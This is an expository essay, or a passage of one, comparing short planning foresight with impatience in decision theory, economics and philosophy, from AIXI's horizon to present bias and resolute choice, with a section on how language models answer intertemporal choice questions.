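The question matters to Hutter because of AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could carry out the calculation. The model ignores how much computation planning requires, so the designer needs another basis for choosing AIXI's horizon, or how far ahead it looks.

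*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of the model, compares several options. A fixed lifetime gives the right answer if the designer knows how long the agent will run, but the designer usually doesn't, because people tend to run a system longer when its results are good. Geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for every step of delay, removes the need for an end date but introduces an arbitrary time scale.

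Hutter's 2006 paper describes the drawback of that time scale. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 effectively plans no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. It keeps to its plans, but for any such horizon, some task requires a longer one. For example, a five-step horizon is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

Whether an agent is consistent depends on how the weights it gives rewards change over time. With a moving window of ten steps, a reward at step 12 has no weight at step 2 and full weight at step 3, while a reward at step 11 has full weight at both. The relative importance of the two rewards therefore changes even though the rewards stay the same. With a fixed end date, a reward's weight depends only on its date, so the comparison between two rewards doesn't change. Geometric discounting also preserves the comparison, because moving one step closer to both rewards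 raises their weights by the same factor.

Giving each step a fixed weight lets an agent look further ahead as it ages without overturning its plans. Hutter's example gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At step 10, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 10 steps, and at step 100, half falls on the next 100. But the weight of step 12 relative to step 11 never changes. Hutter finds this growing horizon appealing partly because people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

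Both methods also end the delay in Hutter's example. With his age-based weights, the agent takes b at step 2 and receives 0.5. With geometric discounting at 0.95, it waits until step 5 and receives 0.8. In each case it acts at the step it originally planned. Other forms of discounting bring procrastination back. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated agent related to AIXI procrastinated under hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience rather than short foresight.

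Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an early paper on AIXI, describes the agent's lifespan as the model's only significant arbitrary choice. It suggests that any sufficiently large and simple number might do, such as 2^(2^16), which has nearly 20,000 digits. But it allows that the horizon may turn out to be a central problem for any general theory of planning.

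### What the agent assumes about the unseen part

Few models of people assign zero value to everything beyond the window. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, households and firms plan over an infinite future but forecast prices and interest rates for only N periods. They assume that these stay constant afterwards, at a level that may come from an average of past values, and calculate a terminal value from that assumption.

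In this economy, a household reverses its plan because it was wrong about the constant interest rate it assumed beyond its forecast window. Suppose it forecasts a rate of 4 per cent for next year and assumes 4 per cent from then on. A year later, the window has moved forward and the household sees that the rate will fall to 2 per cent, so it changes its savings plan. If rates did stay at 4 per cent, the terminal value would be right and the household would keep its plan. The moving window makes plans unstable even without an extra preference for immediate rewards.

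The forecasts must also agree with what the model economy does when everyone acts on them. As a result, forecast errors in the simulations unexpectedly grow as people look further ahead. People with more foresight respond to more of the coming fluctuations, which makes the economy more variable and harder to predict. The errors must eventually shrink as foresight approaches the unlimited, correct forecasting that economists usually assume. Greater depth also changes the problem here, whereas the problem was fixed when the firm with a depth of 2 did worse than the firm with a depth of 1.

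*Preference at First Sight* drops the assumption that an agent sees the same distance along every path. Its model specifies which continuations are visible from each point in a decision tree. The agent cannot lose sight of a continuation by moving towards it, so the model excludes changes of plan caused by forgetting. Every partial path has its own payoff, and the agent uses the payoff at the edge of its view as the terminal value. It works backwards from these payoffs, takes one step and repeats the calculation with its new view.

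In one example, Alice benefits from changing her plan. She chooses left or right twice. From best to worst, she ranks the outcomes right-right, left-left, right-left and left-right. At first she sees only left-right and right-left, so she goes right and plans to go left next. Then she sees right-right, so she goes right again and gets her best outcome. If she had also seen left-left at the start, she would have gone left and ended with her second-best outcome.

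The paper also covers when this step-by-step procedure finds the same path as planning with full sight. Correctly ranking the positions in view is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The agent can rank them all correctly and still miss a better path that it never sees. It can also find the best path when its ranking differs from the true one, for example because a first step with a low payoff of its own leads to a high one.

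The two procedures can agree only if each stage of the best path comes into view in time, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. The firm at depth 2 could see the delivery option at every step and still passed it up, because the bonus looked better when it appeared.

### Agents that expect to change course

The agents described so far do not anticipate their own reversals. In *Limited Foresight* (2003), the economist Andrew Lilico uses the term "naive" for the approach that treats a problem as if it ended at the horizon. He contrasts it with Philippe Jehiel's 1995 approach. Jehiel's agents also have a limited view, but they know that the problem continues, and they have learned from experience what they will do at each later step within their view.

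Lilico illustrates the difference with a small decision tree. Going down at the first fork pays 1 and ends the problem. Going up pays nothing yet and leads to a second fork, where up pays 2 and down pays 0 but leads to something better later, which the agent cannot see from the start. A naive agent goes up, intending to go up again for the 2. At the second fork it sees further and goes down, as an agent with perfect foresight would have done.

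Jehiel's agent knows from experience that it always goes down at the second fork, although it cannot see why from the first. It therefore expects 0 from going up, and goes down at the first fork for 1. It does worse than the naive agent because it correctly predicts its move at the second fork but not the payoff that follows.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected to both the naive concept and Jehiel's. He argued that in a game with several players, the naive concept implies that the others can predict a player's later moves while the player predicts them wrongly. Lilico accepts this, and thinks the concept best suits finite problems with a single agent that is unaware of its limited foresight. Rubinstein also objected that agents in Jehiel's concept take their own future behaviour as given, although they surely have some control over it. Lilico proves in reply that Jehiel's concept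 is equivalent to one in which agents control their later actions but ignore any plan they would not follow.

Jehiel and Lilico use the concept to explain why people might smoke when they are young and stop when they are older. Payoffs in their main example depend on what the person did in the last two periods:

| Last two periods | Smoke now | Don't smoke now |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked in neither | 0 | 10 |
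| Smoked only in the latest | 11 | 3 |
| Smoked in both | 9 | 0 |
| Smoked only in the earlier | 8 | 4 |

Never smoking is worth 10 per period and regular smoking is worth 9, so a patient person with perfect foresight would not smoke. Starting is unpleasant, the period just after starting is very enjoyable, and stopping is hard.

When a person looks two periods ahead, expecting to smoke can make smoking the better choice, so the expectation fulfils itself. A non-smoker who expects to smoke next period gets 0 now and 11 next period if he starts now, against 10 now and 0 next period if he waits, so he starts. A regular smoker gets 18 by carrying on and 8 by stopping for one period, so he carries on.

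With three periods in view, smoking no longer sustains itself, because a non-smoker who expects to smoke in the next two periods would get 20 by starting now but 21 by waiting one period. Instead, not smoking sustains itself. A regular smoker who expects not to smoke in the next two periods gets 14 by stopping now and 13 by smoking once more. With only two periods in view, the same smoker would get 4 by stopping and 9 by smoking.

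The smoker stops because his foresight has grown from two periods to three, which he did not expect. Jehiel and Lilico's explanation requires no change in his tastes and no new information about health. With a moving horizon, by contrast, the window stays the same length. They suggest that foresight lengthens with age and argue that their payoffs are plausible, but they do not estimate either from data.

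The naive moving-window model gives quite different results with the same payoffs. If a non-smoker chooses all the actions in his window, he never starts smoking at any depth, because not smoking always gives him the higher total. A regular smoker would need a depth of 17 to stop, because the early loss from stopping takes that long to recover at one extra point per period. Two models with equally short foresight can therefore predict different behavior, depending on how they treat a person's later choices.

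Lilico also applies Jehiel's concept to a central bank that can temporarily raise employment by creating more inflation than people expect. Part of that gain carries over into later periods, so a bank with longer foresight sees more of it and has a stronger incentive to create surprise inflation. The public anticipates this, so inflation ends up higher. A banker who looks two periods ahead and never retires also produces more inflation than one who will leave after two periods, because the permanent banker always has another period in view while the other's fixed end date gets closer.

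### When the window moves but the view does not

An agent does not always learn something new as it moves forward in time. In the construction task from *Capability-Gated Planning*, an agent tries to answer a question about a hidden system. It can take weak measurements immediately or build a chain of tools that allows a precise measurement. Each tool requires the one before it, and building a tool provides no information about the answer.

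The precise measurement takes one step after the last tool, so the planner succeeded only when its depth H was large enough to fit both the chain of c tools and the measurement (c + 1 ≤ H). This boundary held in every run, across depths from 1 to 5 and chains of 1 to 4 tools, with five simulated systems for each combination.

A planner whose window is too short to include the precise measurement finds no benefit in building the first tool. Any weak measurement looks better, so the planner takes one and plans again. Measuring does not build any of the required tools, so the precise measurement remains as many steps away as before. The planner therefore makes the same choice after every result and never succeeds.

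The planner would change its plan if something moved it far enough along the chain. With a depth of 3 and a chain of four tools, it can plan as far as the precise measurement once it has two tools, and it will then build the other two itself. Random actions don't reliably get it that far. In one test with a two-tool chain and almost useless weak measurements, a planner that acted at random a tenth of the time failed in all ten runs, building one of the two tools on average.

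A short horizon does not limit a planner that also uses a suitable terminal value, an estimate of what remains beyond the horizon. The paper's own planner looks only one step ahead but adds an estimate of the cost of the tools and measurements still needed, and it reached the goal for every chain length tested. In the main test, with a chain of two tools, it succeeded in all 100 simulated systems. A planner that scored only the information from the next step built no tools and failed in all 100.

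Both parts of the estimate were necessary. When it left out the missing tools, the planner never built any. When it covered only the tools, the planner built both but then wasted its budget on uninformative measurements, because its terminal value did not favour better ones. Hassoon and Dredze designed these simulated tasks to expose the failure, and the tasks do not show how often real research depends on long chains of this kind.

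## Short foresight and impatience told apart

On Thursday a woman plans to write a report on Friday, but on Friday she puts it off until Saturday, although nobody has told her anything new. She may have planned only as far as Friday, and then noticed that Saturday would be quieter. She may be impatient, and have known all along that Saturday would be worse, but the effort mattered more to her once it was due that day. Or she may have forecast poorly, expecting an hour's work on Thursday and four hours' work when Friday came.

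Each cause has a different remedy. The short-sighted planner needs to look further ahead or have better terminal values. The impatient one can promise the report to a colleague by Friday evening. The poor forecaster needs better estimates, and a promise might hurt her, because it would hold her to the plan she made when she knew least. A promise can hurt a short-sighted planner in the same way. If a contract had bound the firm with a depth of 3 to its plan to expand the job, the firm would have lost 8 points.

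### Which discounting keeps plans intact

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. The person has a fixed stock to consume over a period. To value a plan, he multiplies the enjoyment at each date by a weight that depends on how far away the date is, then adds up the results. Enjoyment may also depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September, which may matter because that day is his birthday or because it is a certain number of days away. As the date approaches, the birthday matters just as much, but the number of days left changes.

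Strotz proved that the person will confirm the original plan at every later date only if the weights fall by the same proportion with each unit of delay, so that the weight at delay t is kᵗ for some constant k. Hutter considered this rule, called geometric discounting, for AIXI.

A person may depart from his own plan if the weights he gives to successive days do not fall by a constant ratio. Suppose his enjoyment of an amount is its logarithm, so the best plan divides his stock in proportion to the weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 for today, tomorrow and the day after, he divides a stock of 190 into 100, 50 and 40. Tomorrow he will have 90 left and weights of 1 and 0.5 for the two remaining days, so he will divide it into 60 and 30, consuming 10 more that day than he had planned. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which do fall by a constant ratio, he divides a stock of 175 into 100,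 50 and 25, and the next day he still divides the remaining 75 into 50 and 25.

Strotz calls a person who fails to notice the problem a spendthrift. A person who notices it can bind himself in advance or choose the best of the plans he will actually follow.

The person in this model sees every future date, despite the "myopia" in the title, but the same mathematics applies to a short window. Planning two days ahead with a terminal value of zero is equivalent to giving three days weights of 1, 1 and 0, which break Strotz's rule. Such a planner would divide a stock of 200 into 100, 100 and 0, and the next day would divide the remaining 100 into 50 and 50. The zero weight can mean that the agent does not see the third day or that it does not care about it, and the weights break Strotz's rule either way.

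### Present bias

Present bias is a form of impatience in which an agent gives extra weight to what happens in the current step. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent can see the whole network and wants to reach the goal at the lowest cost, but at every point it multiplies the cost of the current step by a factor b greater than 1 and leaves all later costs unchanged. A naive agent believes it will stop doing this after the current step, while a sophisticated agent knows it will not.

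Suppose b is 2, and writing the report costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the naive agent compares a perceived cost of 2 for working now with 1.5 for working on Friday, so it waits. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25, waits again, and writes the report on Saturday at a cost of 2.25. The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that it would also wait on Friday. It therefore compares 2 for working now with 2.25 for working on Saturday, and writes the report on Thursday at an actual cost of 1.

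An agent that knows it is biased is still biased. If the deadline were Friday, both agents would wait a day and incur a cost of 1.5. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the network.

The proof works backwards from the goal. With only the final step left, the agent cannot choose a longer route, so it takes the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the bound holds at every later point, and that the lowest-cost route from the agent's current position has a first step of cost x and a remaining cost of R. After taking that step, the agent would incur a cost of at most bR, so it estimates the total cost of this option at no more than bx + bR. The option it picks has an estimated cost no higher than that. Since the bias only ever inflates costs, the agent's actual cost is at most b(x + R), which is b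 times the lowest possible total.

A naive agent has no such protection. If the report's cost grows by half each day and the deadline is ten days away, the agent delays every day and incurs a cost of 57.7 instead of 1.

Still, the naive agent sometimes does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose one route has a first step costing 100 and a second costing 1, but halfway along, the agent will be tempted to postpone the second step, which raises that step's cost to 1.9. Another route costs nothing at first and 201.8 later. The naive agent expects no delay, so with b at 2 it perceives the first route's cost as 201 and takes that route, at an actual cost of 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay and perceives the first route's cost as 201.9, so it takes the second route. It incurs almost twice the naive agent's cost to avoid a delay that would have added 0.9.

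When agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs, the naive agent has the better guarantee. Suppose an agent with b = 2, which doubles the perceived value of an immediate reward, can collect one reward, worth 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the naive agent plans to wait until Saturday, but on Friday the 1.5 feels like 3, so it takes that reward. The sophisticated agent knows it would do the same on Friday, so on Thursday it compares a perceived 2 with 1.5 and takes the 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the network grows.

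These agents see every later cost and reward, so a longer horizon would not help any of them.

### A patient agent that looks impatient

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) starts with an agent that has no impatience. The agent cares equally about every date but has to guess how good future events will be. Before thinking about a particular event, it expects a value of zero on average, with variance σᵤ². It then imagines the event and forms a forecast s, which is right on average but noisy. The noise has variance σₑ²t, which grows in proportion to the delay t before the event.

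A sensible agent trusts a noisy forecast less. Bayes' rule for normal distributions gives the forecast a weight equal to the prior variance divided by the total variance:

estimate = s × σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²t) = s / (1 + αt), where α = σₑ²/σᵤ²

Across many forecasts, an event worth u therefore looks, on average, as if it were worth u/(1 + αt). This is a hyperbolic discount function, a standard description of human impatience, even though the agent does not discount future events.

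With α = 1, an agent choosing between 6 now and 10 one step later values the 6 at 6 and the 10 at 10/2, or 5, so it takes the 6. Ten steps before the 6 is available, it values the 6 at 6/11, or 0.55, and the 10 at 10/12, or 0.83, so it prefers the 10. It still prefers the 10 one step before the 6 is available, by 3.33 to 3.

These are averages, and individual forecasts vary around them. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5, Gabaix and Laibson's formula implies that 44 per cent of agents would choose the 6 from ten steps away and 66 per cent would choose it when it is available immediately.

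The discounting resembles a planning window without a sharp cutoff, because the weight on later outcomes falls gradually as the forecasts get worse. An observer who fitted a discount function to these agents' choices would recover 1/(1 + αt) and could easily mistake it for a preference.

Short foresight and impatience predict different valuations when the agent's prior is not centred on zero, because uncertain forecasts shrink towards the value the agent expects on average. Suppose events of some kind are worth 1 on average. An event worth 0.5 then looks better the further away it is. With α at 0.1, an event worth −1 looks neutral from ten steps away and good from further away. Impatience cannot explain this change of sign, because positive discount weights can make a bad event seem less bad but not good.

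Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who would lose 2 by avoiding a pothole or 4 by hitting it. She usually loses 1 to a pothole, and from a distance she sees this one so poorly that her forecast gets a weight of only a tenth and the usual loss gets the rest. On average she expects to lose 1.3, so she drives on and loses 4. She makes this mistake because she underestimates the damage, even though she cares about it fully.

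### Tests and their weak points

Several tests can help to distinguish these causes. The table gives the predictions for an agent with only one of them.

| Test | Short moving window | Present bias | Noisy forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to remove later options | No demand from a naive agent | Demand only from a sophisticated agent | No demand |
| Give more thinking time or practice | The agent may look further | No direct effect | Forecasts improve and discounting falls |
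| Spell out later consequences | The plan may change | No change | The plan may change |
| Bring a choice between 6 and a later 10 closer | Can switch from 6 to 10 | Can switch from 10 to 6 | Can switch from 10 to 6 |

The demand for commitment devices has received the most attention. Someone who pays to make a future option unavailable apparently expects to misuse it. Gabaix and Laibson's agents would never pay, because they expect to be better informed later. A naive impatient agent would not pay either, because it wrongly believes it will follow its plan. A lack of demand therefore fits all three causes. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of research on choices over time, Ericson and Laibson (2018) note that people rarely buy pure commitment and usually offer little for it even in experiments designed to measure the demand.

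A willingness to pay for commitment is more informative but still ambiguous. In some models of temptation, a person would pay to rule out a nap even though she would exercise anyway, because resisting the nap is unpleasant. Short foresight can also create demand for commitment. Jehiel's agent avoids the second fork because it expects to go down there. It would pay up to 1 point to have the option of going down removed, and so would give up the better outcome that lies beyond it.

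Tests of thinking time and experience fit the forecasting account fairly well. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people who had an hour to think before dividing a task between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided at once. Other studies find that people with experience of a task procrastinate less, and that people whose attention is occupied discount more. Monkeys appear to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing.

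None of this distinguishes noisy forecasts from a short window, because time and practice can also help an agent search further ahead. It also doesn't rule out impatience, because an hour's delay may let a temptation pass, and experience may teach a naive person to expect her own bias and plan around it.

Higher stakes should also encourage better forecasts or deeper search, as Diasakos predicted. But in one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a larger reward makes a present-biased agent refuse a job. The agent has a b of 2, so it counts immediate costs double. It must first complete a stage with a cost of 3, and can then either finish at once for another 3 or postpone the rest, at a later cost of 5. If the reward is 9, the agent knows it would abandon the postponed work, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 when the time came. It therefore expects to finish at once, sees the total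 cost as 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and accepts the job. If the reward is 10, it would be willing to complete the postponed work, so it expects to postpone. It now sees the total cost as 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and refuses. It accepts again if the reward is 11.

Spelling out later consequences is the most direct test of foresight. If someone told the firm with a depth of 2 about the penalty of 10, it would deliver as planned, while a firm that had already seen the penalty and cared little about it would not change course. In a field study cited by Gabaix and Laibson, researchers explained to older workers how delaying retirement raises their Social Security payments, and the workers' labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. But an explanation may do more than extend someone's foresight, since it may also supply facts the person could not have known, make a distant outcome more vivid or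 sound like advice. If the person's behaviour does not change, they may not have taken in the explanation.

The direction of a switch can also help distinguish short foresight from impatience. An agent that looks three steps ahead, with a terminal value of zero, will see the 6 before the 10. It plans to take the 6 and changes to the 10 when that comes into view, whereas present bias and noisy forecasts produce a switch from the 10 to the 6. This test only works for simple pairs of rewards. The firm with a depth of 2 abandoned a safe delivery for a bonus because it could not yet see the penalty, and its switch looks like impatience. Risk can also look like impatience. Ericson and Laibson explain that even a perfectly patient person should discount a promised payment that may never arrive, and that her discounting can be hyperbolic if she is unsure how large the risk is.

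Combining the tests works better. An experimenter can make every later consequence explicit to the agent and then check whether it still reverses its commitments. Any reversals that remain cannot come from short foresight. If the agent also values the outcomes correctly in advance, impatience is the more likely cause, even if the agent shows no interest in commitment.

### What language models choose

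Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 language models from six companies a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model had to state the first question at which it would choose to wait.

Some instructions told the model to act as a finance minister, a person living in Iran or someone in a national disaster, and others told it to focus on the future or on the present. The main measure was the difference in average discount factor between the future-oriented and present-oriented instructions, which could be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to focus on the future, and no model adapted its answers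 to the country. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied widely.

This list cannot detect a reversal because every question uses the same delays, one week and four weeks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a design that can detect one, offering a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, then adding the same long delay to both. A model that takes the smaller reward without the added delay and the larger one with it shows the pattern of hyperbolic discounting, though the cause could still be present bias, noisy forecasts or risk.

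Mazyaki and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek's model, which had switched at question 7 in one run and question 5 in another, replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where people usually switch. It also mentioned Laibson's research. Qwen3 gave a similar account. Explanations given afterwards may not describe how a model reached its answer, but these are at least consistent with imitation.

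*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) reports results from the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The score is k in the formula amount/(1 + kt), which gives the present value of money received after t days. Gabaix and Laibson's formula has the same form, so a score alone cannot distinguish a preference from poor forecasting. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025, and Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model each scored 0.0016. Kirby's human controls had scored 0.013. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, and at Qwen3-4B's rate it is worth $93.

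The models looked very patient on this measure, but the result did not hold when the method changed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues next varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate amount, to find where each answer flipped. Qwen3-4B's median k rose to 0.018 and its mean to 0.076, about 30 times its questionnaire score. When it reasoned in writing first, they found a flipping point in only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. For Qwen3-8B, written reasoning instead raised the number of flipping points from 8 to 12.

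The reasoning sometimes contradicted the answer. When Qwen3-4B was instructed to act as a heroin patient, its reasoning favored taking $14 today, but it then chose $280 in 19 days. Under the same instructions, Qwen3-8B mostly chose to wait when it reasoned in writing, and its reasoning described waiting as part of recovery. Real heroin patients had discounted delayed rewards about twice as steeply as the controls.

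Other studies cast doubt on a stable discount rate. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, over delays from one month to 50 years. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not choose the later payment more consistently as the premium for waiting rose or the delay shortened. The models and questions differ too much between these studies to show a trend, but a model with a fixed preference should at least be more willing to wait for a larger payment.

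Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues comes closer to testing foresight, because patience does not affect the right answer. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline, and when it was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. In those cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger payment about half the time, and with a two-year deadline it changed its answer whenever the order of the options changed. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. However, the task requires comparing two stated dates, which takes very little planning.

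Adding a fixed pattern of values to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at one layer made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times higher. The model therefore contains something related to time that influences its choices, but this could equally reflect a preference or learned associations between certain situations and answers.

The payment questions are weak evidence about foresight because the prompt states every outcome. They also do not establish a preference, because the model never receives the money and its answers depend heavily on the format. Imitation is a plausible explanation, but the low questionnaire scores show that the models do not simply reproduce average human answers. Some of their written reasoning resembles stock financial advice. For example, Qwen3-4B warned about inflation over a delay of seven days.

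A more useful experiment would vary steps and time separately. Researchers could keep a penalty 30 days away and increase the number of steps needed to discover it from two to six, then keep the steps fixed and change the delay. A short-sighted agent should respond to the number of steps, and an impatient one to the number of days.

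## What keeps an early intention in force

At step 1, the firm with the job to prepare reconsidered its plan and chose whichever option scored best at that point. Many agents treat their plans differently. Some expect to change their minds and plan around it, some stick to a plan they would no longer choose, and some never reconsider.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best and assumes it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best first step given that prediction. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when it would now choose something else.

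*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), a chapter on the philosophy of rational choice, describes someone who wants to watch one episode of a TV show in her coffee break and then go back to work. She knows that after one episode she will want a second. At every moment she prefers one episode to none, but at the start of the break she prefers none to two. If she is sophisticated, she expects one episode to lead to two, so she watches none. If she is naive, she watches two, and if she is resolute, she stops after the first.

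The firm could skip the job for 1, or prepare and then either deliver for 3 or expand the job for a bonus of 5 and a later penalty of 10. These are its final totals:

| Depth | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

At depth 2, the sophisticated firm knows that it would expand the job if it prepared. Expanding earns nothing inside its window, so it skips. At depth 3, it knows that it would deliver, so it prepares and collects 3. The resolute firm does what it intended at step 0, which was to deliver at depth 2 and expand at depth 3.

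At depth 2, the firm could not have calculated its reversal. It would expand because of the bonus, which lies one step beyond its window at step 0. An agent with a depth of H will make the last choice in its plan H − 1 steps from now, using a window of H steps, so it has to look 2H − 1 steps ahead to predict that choice by calculation. With three options per step, an agent with a depth of 5 would have to trace 19,683 routes instead of 243. If it could search that far, it would do better to use the deeper search to choose its plan.

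An agent can predict its own behaviour from experience instead of calculating it, as Jehiel's agents do without knowing why they behave as they do. The firm might know only how often it follows through on plans of this kind. If it delivers with probability q and otherwise gets nothing that it can foresee, preparing is worth 3q, so it should prepare only if q is more than a third. But a firm that remembered expanding earlier jobs would usually remember the penalties too. It could then lower its terminal value for an expanded job and deliver without predicting its own behaviour.

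An agent can also predict a reversal without knowing whether to prevent it. At depth 2, the sophisticated firm would pay up to 2 for a contract that forced it to deliver, since this would raise its expected result from 1 to 3. At depth 3, expanding looks worth 5 at step 0 and delivering looks worth 3, so the firm would pay just as much for a contract that forced it to expand, even though only the delivery contract would actually help it.

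Sophistication seems to be uncommon among people. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded both what participants chose and how they valued their options. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

### Whether a plan is a reason to act

The philosopher Michael Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes plans as a way for agents with limited knowledge and powers of thought to organise what they do over time. Once a plan settles a question, the agent can work out the means and disregard options that don't fit. Bratman does not think agents should stick to every plan. If a law student learns something that gives her conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law, staying with criminal law would be stubborn, and she can switch without giving up her plan to earn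 the degree.

The case for keeping a plan is strongest when the agent cannot rank its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham must choose between obeying God and saving his son, and neither option is better. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac on a mountain, then turns back at its foot. Each decision is defensible, but he ends up worse off than if he had refused to set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. If he had treated the question as settled at either point, he would have avoided that particular loss.

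Others hold that a plan gives no reason to act once the agent sees a better option. If the plan still serves the agent's aims, those aims are reason enough to follow it. If it doesn't, the fact that the agent once adopted it seems irrelevant, and following it would mean obeying what *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* calls the "dead hand of the past". Bratman concedes part of this, since someone could hold that plans settle questions only while the agent still judges that the reasons strongly favour them. He answers that people also want to govern their own lives over time, and that this aim can tip the balance towards an earlier resolution. He allows that other aims sometimes outweigh this one, and his answer doesn't apply to an agent that lacks it.

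The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resoluteness by judging the agent's whole way of deciding instead of each action. Under Gauthier's test, which he devised for promises between people, an agent should keep a promise unless keeping it would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. The chapter on temptation objects that this defence needs a fixed standard for comparing ways of deciding. The TV viewer has no such standard, because before the first episode the best way of deciding is one that stops her after that episode, and afterwards it is one that lets her watch a second.

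This objection does not apply to short foresight, because the firm wants the highest total throughout and only what it can see changes. Gauthier's test also happens to work well for this firm. At depth 2, delivering still pays 3, which is more than the 1 for never starting, so the firm delivers. At depth 3, it sees that its plan to expand would end at −5, so it is free to drop the plan and deliver, again for 3. But if a payment of 20 followed the penalty, the depth-2 firm would still deliver for 3, while a naive firm would expand and collect 15. The test lets an agent drop a plan that has turned out badly, but it also keeps the agent from switching to something better when the old plan is still acceptable.

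Bratman's own safeguard is harder for a short-sighted agent to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a rational planner will generally avoid changing a plan in ways it will later regret. The depth-2 firm will regret expanding the job, but it cannot foresee this regret when it decides.

Much of this debate concerns temptation, where an agent should distrust its later view. There is more reason to trust the later view when the planning window has moved forward, because it covers all the remaining steps of the old plan and one more. Even so, the extra step misled the firm at depth 2.

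### Intentions formed without a forecast

People often form intentions without asking whether they will keep them. *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* defends this habit as a sensible way to save effort. It describes an agent who predicts her own later choices only when her goals require it. For example, before she puts money into a bond fund that charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals within six months, she considers whether she is likely to withdraw it that soon. She wouldn't consider this if withdrawals were always free.

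In the essay's television example, the writer often intends to watch a single programme before bed, without working out whether she will stop at one. On nights when she can sleep late, watching too much is still better than watching nothing, so a forecast would not change her decision to start watching. The viewer in the coffee break does need a forecast, because two episodes are worse for her than none. The firm is in the same position, since preparing and then failing to deliver is worse than skipping.

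An agent of this kind can form intentions that she has no reason to carry out. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink. Someone who thinks ahead will see that by the afternoon she will have nothing to gain from drinking. If that makes her sure that she won't drink, she can't intend to. The agent in the essay does not think that far ahead, because the payment depends only on the intention, so she forms it and gets the money. Gauthier and McClennen argue instead that it is rational to form the intention and then to drink, which also earns the money.

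An intention formed in this way lasts only until the agent next considers whether to act on it, so it matters how often the agent does this.

### The price of second thoughts

Because thinking ahead takes effort, an agent looks less far ahead when it plans, which leaves more for a later look to reveal, but it is also less inclined to take that later look. Bratman notes that resisting reconsideration is often a good strategy because reconsidering uses resources and carries risks. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* attributes to McClennen the related argument that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values both when it makes the plan and when it acts.

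A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. An agent should look again only if

chance that looking changes the plan × gain if it does > cost of looking

Suppose the agent puts the chance at 0.2, the gain at 2 and the cost at 0.5. The expected gain is 0.4, which is less than the cost, so it keeps its plan.

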